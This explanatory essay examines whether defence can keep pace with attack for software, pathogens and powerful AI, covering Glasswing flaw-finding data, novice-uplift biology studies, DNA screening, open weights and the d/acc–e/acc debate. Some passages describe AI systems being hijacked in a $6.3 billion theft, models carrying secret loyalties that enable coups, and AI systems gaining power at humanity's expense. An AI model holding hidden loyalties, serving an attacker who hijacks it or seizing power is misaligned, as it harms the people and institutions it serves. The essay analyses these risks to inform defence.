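Kurzweil's most specific safeguard is the broadcast architecture, a design by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle for machines that copy themselves. A living cell carries complete instructions for making another cell, so it can multiply wherever it finds food. Merkle's machines would instead have to get their instructions from a secure central server every time they made a copy, and the server's operators could stop the copying by withholding the instructions. Kurzweil suggested that engineers might eventually make living things safer in the same way, by replacing DNA with nanomachinery that depends on a server.

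This safeguard works only if a machine's builders choose to include it. Someone who wanted to cause destruction could leave it out, and Kurzweil admitted in the lecture that determined people could defeat it. It is therefore most useful against accidents, which Kurzweil did not consider the main danger because causing destruction on a massive scale takes "very exquisite engineering" aimed at that goal. Joy was more worried about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. The Australian mousepox experiment, which Kurzweil himself cites, supports Joy, since the researchers made a virus more dangerous without meaning to.

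Kurzweil relied on defensive nanobots to counter deliberate attacks. Robert Freitas had proposed mass-producing them in factories so that they wouldn't need to copy themselves. Kurzweil thought this would be enough at first, but that defenders would eventually have to copy themselves as the attackers did. But defensive nanobots spreading through the environment would look just like the hidden first stage of an attack, and Joy pointed out that they could attack the people they were supposed to protect.

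### Joy's case that defence must be perfect

In *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), Joy told Walker that he expected defences to fail in biology. A defender would have to stop every virus, including ones nobody had seen before, and he thought such a perfect immune system was impossible. He also expected the number of possible attackers to grow, because the barrier to entry would fall and eventually disappear as genetics came to rely more on computing and less on laboratory work.

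There is good reason to think biology differs from software in this way. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that public knowledge of software helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. When researchers publish a weakness in the human immune system, nobody can update the body the way programmers update software.

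But Joy exaggerates when he says that the defence must be perfect. An epidemic shrinks once each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other person on average. If each would normally infect *R* others, defenders need to prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of those infections, which is two-thirds when *R* is 3 and nine-tenths when *R* is 10. Some measures, such as good masks and cleaner indoor air, work even against airborne viruses that nobody has identified. A defence that prevents nine infections in ten could save a civilisation, though many people could still die before the outbreak ended.

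### What happens when both sides improve

The offence–defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more. It gives the example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is little use because the enemy can go round it, so doubling its length more than doubles its value. Similarly, a defender of software may gain little from finding a few flaws but a lot from finding nearly all of them.

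Suppose a computer system has *N* flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability *p*, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability *q*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of openings is *N* × *p* × (1 − *q*). The table compares three kinds of defender for a system with 1,000 flaws.

| Attacker's chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | Openings if the defender fixes flaws equally well (*q* = *p*) | Openings if the defender finds flaws equally well but fixes only half of them (*q* = *p*/2) | Openings if the defender never improves (*q* = 0.1) |
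|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 375 | 450 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 495 | 810 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 500 | 891 |

If AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts a dangerous period followed by a safer one. Better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. The danger peaks when each side finds half of the flaws. After that, the defender has fixed so many that further progress leaves the attacker with fewer to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

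The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. New flaws help the attacker, so the defender has to find them faster than programmers create them. The model also counts openings without weighting them by how much harm each could do. One opening can be enough for an attacker, and with 1,000 flaws the expected number of openings doesn't fall below one until both sides find about 99.9% of them.

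Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, although somebody still has to write a fix and users have to install it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. In the third column of the table, where defenders fix only half of what they find, the number of openings never falls, however good their tools become. In this simple model, the safer period arrives only if they fix more than half.

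The last column roughly represents biology if people can't patch their bodies, in which case better tools only make things worse. This extends the model, since Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work. The closest case they studied is a ship under missile attack. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, with an 80% chance of success, and every missile that gets through hits the ship, 10 missiles produce 2 hits on average and 100 missiles produce 20. Matching the number of missiles doesn't stop the hits from rising, because the ship can't cover the whole sky with interceptors.

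Even in computer security, defenders don't automatically keep pace with attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that keeping pace depends on companies spending money on defence, and that if only attackers invest, they gain the advantage.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Kurzweil's evidence is that defences have coped so far. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues that this may be luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and their only strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black ones.

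Nuclear weapons would have been much harder to control if they had been easy to make. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass and batteries from the world. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, even in an optimistic version of this scenario.

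Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

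Ease of use matters so much because it increases the number of people who can build such a weapon, and so the chance that at least one of them is willing to use it. Suppose one person in a million would use it. If only 1,000 people can build it, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 0.1%. If a million people can, the chance is 63%, and with ten million, a willing person among them is nearly certain.

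Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. Even if it is true, civilisation isn't necessarily doomed, since people could invent a protection or change the conditions that make them vulnerable. But he thinks general protection against black balls would require far more preventive policing and global governance, possibly including constant worldwide surveillance, and these measures carry obvious dangers of their own.

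In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the common claim that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to do great damage. He says he has seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking, and he worries about basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases. This is a fair reply to people who say the danger is already rising, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a single discovery could make mass destruction easy without any trend beforehand.

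### What AI can do for hackers and defenders

Computer security is the best current test of Kurzweil's argument. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so that they could repair their software before others had similar models.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and developing an exploit that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit development, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

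The improvement in finding flaws is less clear. In April, the number of newly recorded serious flaws at 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so part of the rise may come from people searching harder. Epoch AI also cites the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

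The model's clearest gain is in turning flaws into attacks, which seems to favour attackers. But defenders can use the same skill to check whether a flaw is real, so they waste less time on false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this may be one of the model's main practical benefits.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn reports that the institute, a British government body, could not tell whether the model could seriously damage well-defended systems. Basic precautions may therefore still provide a good deal of protection.

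### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

The first Glasswing results showed how quickly AI can find software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from Glasswing between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams as Glasswing Finds* (2026).

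Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Including less serious flaws, they had fixed 97 of 1,596, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (Openwall, 2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company said progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and repair flaws, rather than on how fast they could find them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number of fixes suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

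The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed then grew. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared Anthropic's records from September and November. In those two months Anthropic added 11,813 possible flaws to its open-source total, bringing it to 37,966, and the number marked as fixed rose by 15, to 217. Most of the 37,966 were still unpublished. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 5,276 published entries remained after VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, and that projects had fixed about 4% of these.

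Some of the reports also wasted maintainers' time. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 of the reports. Of the 34 that were public by early November, the project had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess nine.

The public record misses many repairs, so 4% is not a sound estimate of the defenders' success rate to use in the model. VulnCheck counted 442 officially catalogued flaws that Anthropic had helped to find, about twice the number of fixes in Anthropic's record. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the repairs companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products never appear in that record. Businesses can also move much faster than volunteers. Anthropic says customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they were working on their own code.

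So far, attackers have made little use of these discoveries. VulnCheck found that they had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws. Most of the flaws may not be very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed the important ones in time. Seven months is also a short period, and attackers may have found other flaws that nobody has reported.

Anthropic is trying to keep defenders ahead by giving them more capable tools than it gives ordinary users. The Hacker News reports that in one test, the company's safeguards blocked an ordinary user of Claude Opus 5.5 from carrying out any of 50 hacking tasks. Approved security testers could attempt all 50, and the model completed 34. In the mathematical model with 1,000 flaws, a lead like this cuts the number of openings from 250, when both sides are at 0.5, to 50, when defenders reach 0.9 and attackers stay at 0.5. But the lead lasts only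 until attackers get a similar AI model without safeguards, and Anthropic said in May that many companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview.

The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written fixes may also introduce new flaws. If programmers accept these fixes without checking them, the number of flaws may not fall as assumed in the model.

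### A broken code and a stolen fortune

Flaws are easiest to fix before anyone depends on the system that contains them. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and its designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and no customers had to replace it because nobody had put it into use.

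This was a success for defence, but the same ability could threaten codes that people already use. Replacing such a code would mean updating computers, bank cards and other devices worldwide, which would take far longer than a day.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 shows another way attackers can gain. They took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea. According to a *Futurism* report on Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, told *The Jerusalem Post* that the hijacked tool was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft is therefore weak evidence that AI has made hackers more skilful, but better evidence that companies create new openings when they give AI tools access to valuable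 systems. The model leaves out these new openings because it assumes a fixed number of flaws.

### Whether AI helps novices in biology

Nobody can safely test whether AI would help someone carry out a biological attack. Researchers instead compare how well novices do on related tasks with AI and with only the internet.

Novices do much better on written biology tasks when they have AI. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which graders scored people's plans for obtaining a biological weapon. People who had only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had the model averaged 63%. A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices eight sets of security-relevant biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts who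 had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. About 90% of participants said the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty.

The results in a real laboratory were much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a summer 2025 trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the skills needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

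Those percentages amount to four and five people, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completing the whole set. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

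Together these studies suggest that AI in 2025 made it much easier to learn what to do in the laboratory but helped much less with doing it. This is some comfort, because practical skill still limits who can make a dangerous virus. It is also evidence, so far, against Joy's prediction that this barrier would disappear as biology became computational. But all three studies tested models that are now more than a year old, and people who already have laboratory skills might gain more from AI's knowledge than novices would.

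### Screening orders for DNA

One way to stop an attacker is to control the supply of DNA. Many researchers order it from specialist companies, which can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Bostrom recommends going further, with a small number of closely monitored companies making DNA for everyone so that people couldn't buy their own synthesis machines.

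Governments have moved slowly. Many of the largest companies screen orders voluntarily, but at the start of 2026 no American federal law required every company to do so. A customer refused by one company may therefore find another that doesn't check. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise the government's screening rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

Screening software also has to keep up with AI. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening programs had missed many AI-designed variants of harmful proteins. The researchers had warned the programs' makers before publishing, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. This is much as Kurzweil would expect, since screening is software that its makers can patch, unlike a human body. But missing about 3% matters more here than in a spam filter,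 because a single dangerous order might be enough to cause serious harm.

If an attacker gets past these controls, the defenders' position is worse. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that having the better AI may not help them. Even a very capable system for predicting protein structure might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology, and says that AI may increase it.

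### Where defence has the better chance

Kurzweil's argument is plausible for software in the long run. Defenders can search their own code before they release it, and one repair can protect millions of users. In the near term, the risk is greater for organisations that depend on volunteers or old equipment, because AI finds their flaws much faster than anyone fixes them. A small hospital could therefore be much more exposed than a large company.

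The computer-virus argument gives much less support for optimism in biology. The difficulty of laboratory work still limits attackers, but that protection could weaken as AI and automated laboratories improve. The case for optimism depends on governments making DNA screening universal and paying for cleaner air, protective equipment and faster vaccine production before an attack. These measures would raise the defenders' chances even against an unknown virus, so the outcomes in the last column of the table are not inevitable.

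There is no evidence on whether defences could keep up with self-copying nanobots, because nobody has built one that could survive in the open. Kurzweil himself doesn't claim that defences would keep up with superintelligence, since he thinks a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat it faces.

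## Spreading powerful AI widely or keeping it in few hands

According to Bostrom's urn argument, each additional person who can use a dangerous technology makes it more likely that someone will. Many optimists still want as many people as possible to have powerful AI, because they think a small group that kept it to itself would be more dangerous.

### The case for many hands

In 2024 Kurzweil argued for sharing AI widely, hoping it would serve everybody's values and not just those of a few people. He also praised a principle from a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California that superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than one state or organisation. When Musk and Altman launched OpenAI in 2015, Musk said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2024 that if AI is widespread, large institutions with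 plenty of computing power can keep smaller bad actors in check.

These optimists expect AI systems to check one another. If one person uses AI to launch an attack, thousands of others can use theirs to detect and resist it. Anyone trying to seize power would face opponents with equally good tools.

Kurzweil's point about values depends on both who has access to AI and how much of it each person can run. If one person runs a million AI agents and everyone else runs one each, AI will mostly serve that person's purposes.

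People can have access to AI without controlling it. Most users reach a model through the servers of a company that can watch for misuse, but can also change the model or cut them off. Someone who downloads open weights can run and modify the model without anyone's permission. They can also train the safeguards out of it, and the developer can't recall the files.

Some early supporters of openness have become more cautious for this reason. OpenAI had stopped releasing the weights of its leading models by 2020, and in 2025 Zuckerberg said Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

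### One holder, a hundred or ten thousand

If 100 people or organisations hold a powerful AI, and each independently has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 10,000 holders, a catastrophe within the year is nearly certain.

A single holder with the same 0.1% yearly chance of abusing the AI would be much safer. But nobody could resist that holder, and the position would attract people who want power, so the chance of abuse could be far higher. At 10% a year, one holder would be about as dangerous as 105 holders at 0.1% each. Even at 1% a year, the chance of abuse within fifty years is about 40%. The harm could also last longer, since people can rebuild after many kinds of disaster but might never remove a ruler with unmatched AI.

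Optimists reply that the number of defenders grows with the number of attackers. Suppose that whenever one holder attacks, each of the others independently has a 1% chance of stopping the attack. The table gives the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe.

| Number of holders | Nobody can stop an attack | Each other holder has a 1% chance of stopping any attack | Each other holder has a 1% chance of stopping most attacks, but nobody can stop 1 in 100 |
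|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | almost zero | 9.5% |

If defenders have some chance against every attack, the danger peaks at around 100 holders of powerful AI and then almost disappears as the number grows, because an attacker has to get past thousands of defenders. But if one attack in a hundred is unstoppable, 10,000 holders are as dangerous as 100 holders with no defence. The case for wide distribution therefore depends on how many attacks are unstoppable. Engineered biological viruses are more likely to be unstoppable than computer viruses, because the human body can't be patched like software.

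The table also assumes that the holders act independently. Ten thousand copies of the same open model could share a hidden flaw and fail together instead of checking one another.

### Accelerating everything

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Verdon, one of its founders, posts as "Beff Jezos". Its supporters see markets and technology as a single system that improves itself, and they oppose most government attempts to slow or steer it. They want AI companies to build as fast as they can, without a pause or a licensing system.

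In his 2023 essay on AI, Andreessen proposes that large companies and start-ups compete freely, that governments not protect large companies from competitors, and that open-source AI spread without restriction. On this view, regulation is the main cause of monopoly because only large companies can afford to comply with it, while competition keeps power moving from one company to another.

Buterin set out his alternative in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by Andreessen. He shares some of the movement's impatience, and thinks the US Food and Drug Administration is far too slow to approve new treatments. But he doubts that the most profitable technologies are always the ones people need most. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it in the Montreal Protocol, and he sees no sign that markets would have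 protected it on their own.

Buterin is also uneasy about the movement's enthusiasm for military technology. Supporters in 2023 could point to American weapons defending Ukraine. He argues that anyone enthusiastic about such weapons in general has to believe that the strongest military power will nearly always be on the right side, now and in the future.

### What d/acc would speed up

The "d" in Buterin's d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential". Bostrom introduced the idea of differential development, proposing to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Buterin describes four kinds of defence.

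He thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure, compared with missile shields, as a defense against large physical threats such as war. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from the blast and radiation, so anything that helps a town survive without distant suppliers counts as defensive. Satellite internet, which kept Ukraine connected after the 2022 invasion, also counts.

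His biological defences include air filters, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, and wastewater tests for new viruses. He wants local laboratories around the world to be able to make open-source vaccines, and people to take them as a nose spray within a month of an outbreak.

Buterin uses "cyber defence" for defence in cases where reasonable people can agree who the attacker is, such as someone breaking into a bank account. His examples include secure chips in phones and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a fact without revealing anything else. Someone with a digital passport could use such a proof to show that they are a citizen of a country without revealing who they are, so a website could keep out fake accounts without collecting names.

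His last category, "info-defence", covers scams and misinformation, where people often disagree about who is attacking whom. He likes Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds corrections to posts. Its algorithm favours notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, rather than the most popular ones, so no central authority has to decide what is true.

*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes an imagined pandemic in 2042 to show how defensive tools could work together. A day after scientists identify the virus's sequence, pocket air testers receive an update that lets them detect it. Air filters already slow the spread, and 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The pandemic ends in two months without a lockdown order. If those 60% neither caught nor spread the virus, the outbreak would shrink as long as each infected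 person would have infected fewer than 2.5 others with air filters alone.

He has also looked for a broader name for such tools. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which gives people safety and helps them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

### Why easy defence might make people freer

Buterin also prefers defence for a political reason. When attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who can end up ruling them. A community that can easily defend itself can refuse to obey a neighbour or a distant capital and still survive. His main example is Switzerland, which was hard to invade because of its mountains and gives a great deal of power to its cantons and to referendums. He also cites the highland peoples of Zomia, a region of Southeast Asia, who long stayed outside the control of states. He contrasts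 these with the open Eurasian steppe, where armies could move easily and free government did badly.

Buterin picked these examples to illustrate the idea, so they support it only weakly. Switzerland, despite its mountains, denied women the vote in federal elections until 1971. Medieval castles were excellent defences, but they also helped lords dominate the people around them. Buterin recognises this and says he wants defence like Switzerland's rather than feudalism's. Defensive technology seems to favour freedom mainly when ordinary people can afford it and run it themselves, which is why he also insists on decentralisation.

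If decentralisation were abandoned, the remaining option would be the kind of worldwide surveillance that Bostrom has considered as a protection against easily made weapons. Buterin objects that central authorities are often dangerous themselves. He points out that government-funded research may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

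Dropping defence would leave a decentralised form of e/acc. Buterin thinks that this might prevent a dictatorship by one group, but that people would still live under a constant threat of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then never gives up power. It also wouldn't stop AI systems from gaining power at the expense of humans as a whole.

### Objections to d/acc

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen admired Buterin's essay but thought d/acc needed more work. He wrote that it is often hard to say which technologies are defensive. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and a country could use a vaccine to kill people elsewhere by withholding it. Even a plainly defensive technology can make war more likely, since a government with good bomb shelters has less to fear from starting one.

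Nielsen also asks who would pay for safety. Safety is a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they have paid, so companies supply too little of it. His example is the Covid vaccine makers, who kept almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit.

Buterin answered in 2025 that d/acc needs new ways to fund public goods. One is quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A central fund pays the difference between that amount and the donations themselves. A project gets (100 × √1)² = $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. The formula favors broad support over wealth, but Buterin admits that it can turn into a popularity contest, in which widely used software that few people notice gets too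 little money.

In Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Anyone can enter an AI model that estimates answers to the questions the jurors weren't asked. The system then combines the models in whatever way best matches the jurors' answers. These ideas are a serious reply to Nielsen, but Buterin has tried them mainly in the Ethereum community, and equipping a whole country with air filters would need far more money.

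Nielsen's objection about power is harder to answer. He thinks technology puts people at the mercy of those who make the tools, even when the tools are open source, because very few people have the skill to change them. He considered whether people could ask an AI to rewrite their software, but thought few people can specify exactly what they want. Coding agents have weakened this objection since 2023, but someone who depends on an agent to change their software also depends on whoever controls the agent.

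Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He thinks the only sensible protection is for nobody to learn the recipe, and d/acc offers no way to stop people from discovering it. In the worked example, d/acc can reduce the share of unstoppable attacks, but if any remain, more holders still increase the danger.

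### Whether a balance between many AIs would last

Buterin doesn't think that many competing AIs, an approach he calls "polytheistic AI", would automatically keep one another in check. His doubts come partly from his experience with Ethereum, whose developers want users to run several different programs so that a fault in one can't bring down the network. The share of the most popular program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only after Buterin and others deliberately worked to reduce it.

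He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that the balance depends on how AI grows. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. If the growth rate rises over time, a small lead can become a large one.

For example, suppose one company's AI is 10% more capable than its rival's. If both double every year, the leader stays 10% ahead. But if AI does the research, each system's percentage growth rate might be proportional to its own capability. A system that starts at *x*₀ then reaches *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*) after time *t*, where *k* sets the pace. With starting values of 1.1 and 1, the leader is 1.8 times as capable as its rival when *kt* is 0.8, and 11 times as capable when *kt* is 0.9. A shortage of computing power would stop such growth at some point, perhaps before the gap became so large. The rival could also copy the leader's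 methods, which the formula doesn't account for.

Nielsen shares this doubt because, in information industries, a few companies tend to take most of the market. If they are right, releasing many models today wouldn't guarantee a balance of power later. Buterin also points out that a stable balance between superintelligences could still leave people as their pets, which is one reason he hopes humans will merge with AI.

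### The debate between Buterin and Verdon

Buterin and Verdon debated these questions in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. It appeared on 25 March, and the parent firm reposted it on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026). Verdon wanted the fastest possible progress, while Buterin, according to a16z crypto's summary, wanted to accelerate more carefully to avoid concentrated power and a loss of control.

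Coinlive reports that Buterin said he did not oppose AGI but thought it would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He argued that more computing power can't speed up work that genuinely involves people and respects their circumstances. He also complained that some Americans build advanced technology while others in the same city are homeless, and called this extremely unbalanced acceleration.

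Verdon argued that broad, competitive acceleration is itself the best protection against monopoly, according to a second-hand account in BitcoinEthereumNews' *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly*. The article also gives wider e/acc objections to Buterin's approach. Blockchain communities can take weeks to gather enough votes for a decision, while AI changes from month to month. Votes also often depend on how many digital tokens someone owns, so a rich AI company could buy influence over the system meant to restrain it.

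Another objection is that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford, and decentralised software does not change that. This is a serious problem for Buterin and at least as serious for Verdon, because if a handful of companies own most of the chips, faster progress may increase their lead. BitcoinEthereumNews notes that the internet also spread power at first, before a few large platforms concentrated it again.

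Buterin's preference for eight years over four is also incomplete without a plan for the extra time. It would help if people spent it improving defences, but it could also let one company or government get ahead of everyone else.

### How a small group could seize power

Buterin worries that concentrated AI could remove old limits on tyranny. He quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away," to illustrate that even a despot couldn't watch everyone and had to rely on local officials who might not carry out orders. AI can watch and interpret far more than any number of officials could. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees in 2023, and fears that 500 people with similar tools could control a country. An army of robots might also obey orders to fire on crowds, which soldiers have sometimes refused to do.

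Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar made a more detailed case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, overthrowing a government required the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. If AI does the work of soldiers and officials, a leader needs only the AI's loyalty. A developer could also give a model a secret loyalty that persists after a government or army adopts it. A few people inside a company could have sole use of a system far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

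They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties, and share the most powerful capabilities with several institutions. Sharing capabilities this way spreads power without giving everyone the weights. In the worked example, ten holders with no defence against one another have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 9.5% for a hundred. A group of ten would be harder for one person to capture than a single company, though its members could still conspire.

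The public may also prefer limits that apply to everyone over control by a few. In nine polls that Buterin ran on social media, most respondents said they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years than let one company, government or international body have a monopoly on it. Delay won by at least two to one in seven of the polls. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to be people who already distrust central control, so the polls are weak evidence of what other people think.

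### Releasing weights and using the delay

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that some future models may be too dangerous to publish, and that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as by giving researchers special access. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) responds to this kind of worry by arguing that critics should measure marginal risk, which is the danger an open model adds beyond that of search engines and other existing tools.

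Marginal risk is a sensible test, but its result can change as closed models become harder to misuse. In 2023 an open model might have added little risk because closed models were easy to trick into helping. Since then, Anthropic's safeguards have blocked an ordinary user from all 50 hacking tasks in one test. An open model with the same skills and no effective safeguards would now add much more risk.

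Keeping model weights secret only delays the spread of powerful AI. Companies with the most computing power usually reach a new capability first, and others follow as methods improve and chips get cheaper. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now, so he treats even an emergency cut in the world's computing power as a stopgap.

Based on recent prices, five years seems a reasonable guess. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that continued, the $100,000 search that broke HAWK would cost about 27 cents after five years. But prices may not fall so steadily, and the cost of finding a working attack may not fall as fast as the cost of reaching a benchmark score.

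Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should use it to prepare society, because they can't stop the spread for long. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) divides such preparation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. If criminals can clone voices, for example, a company can restrict its cloning service, banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and insurers can compensate victims. A temporary restriction on weights therefore complements Buterin's approach, because it gives people time to build defences.

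### Open weights in 2026

Defenders have little time to fix software flaws before open-weight models catch up with today's best public models. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best public models by some months. Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months in October 2025. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between open models and the best models is wider. By comparison, volunteers had fixed only a small fraction of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's records seven months after Project Glasswing began.

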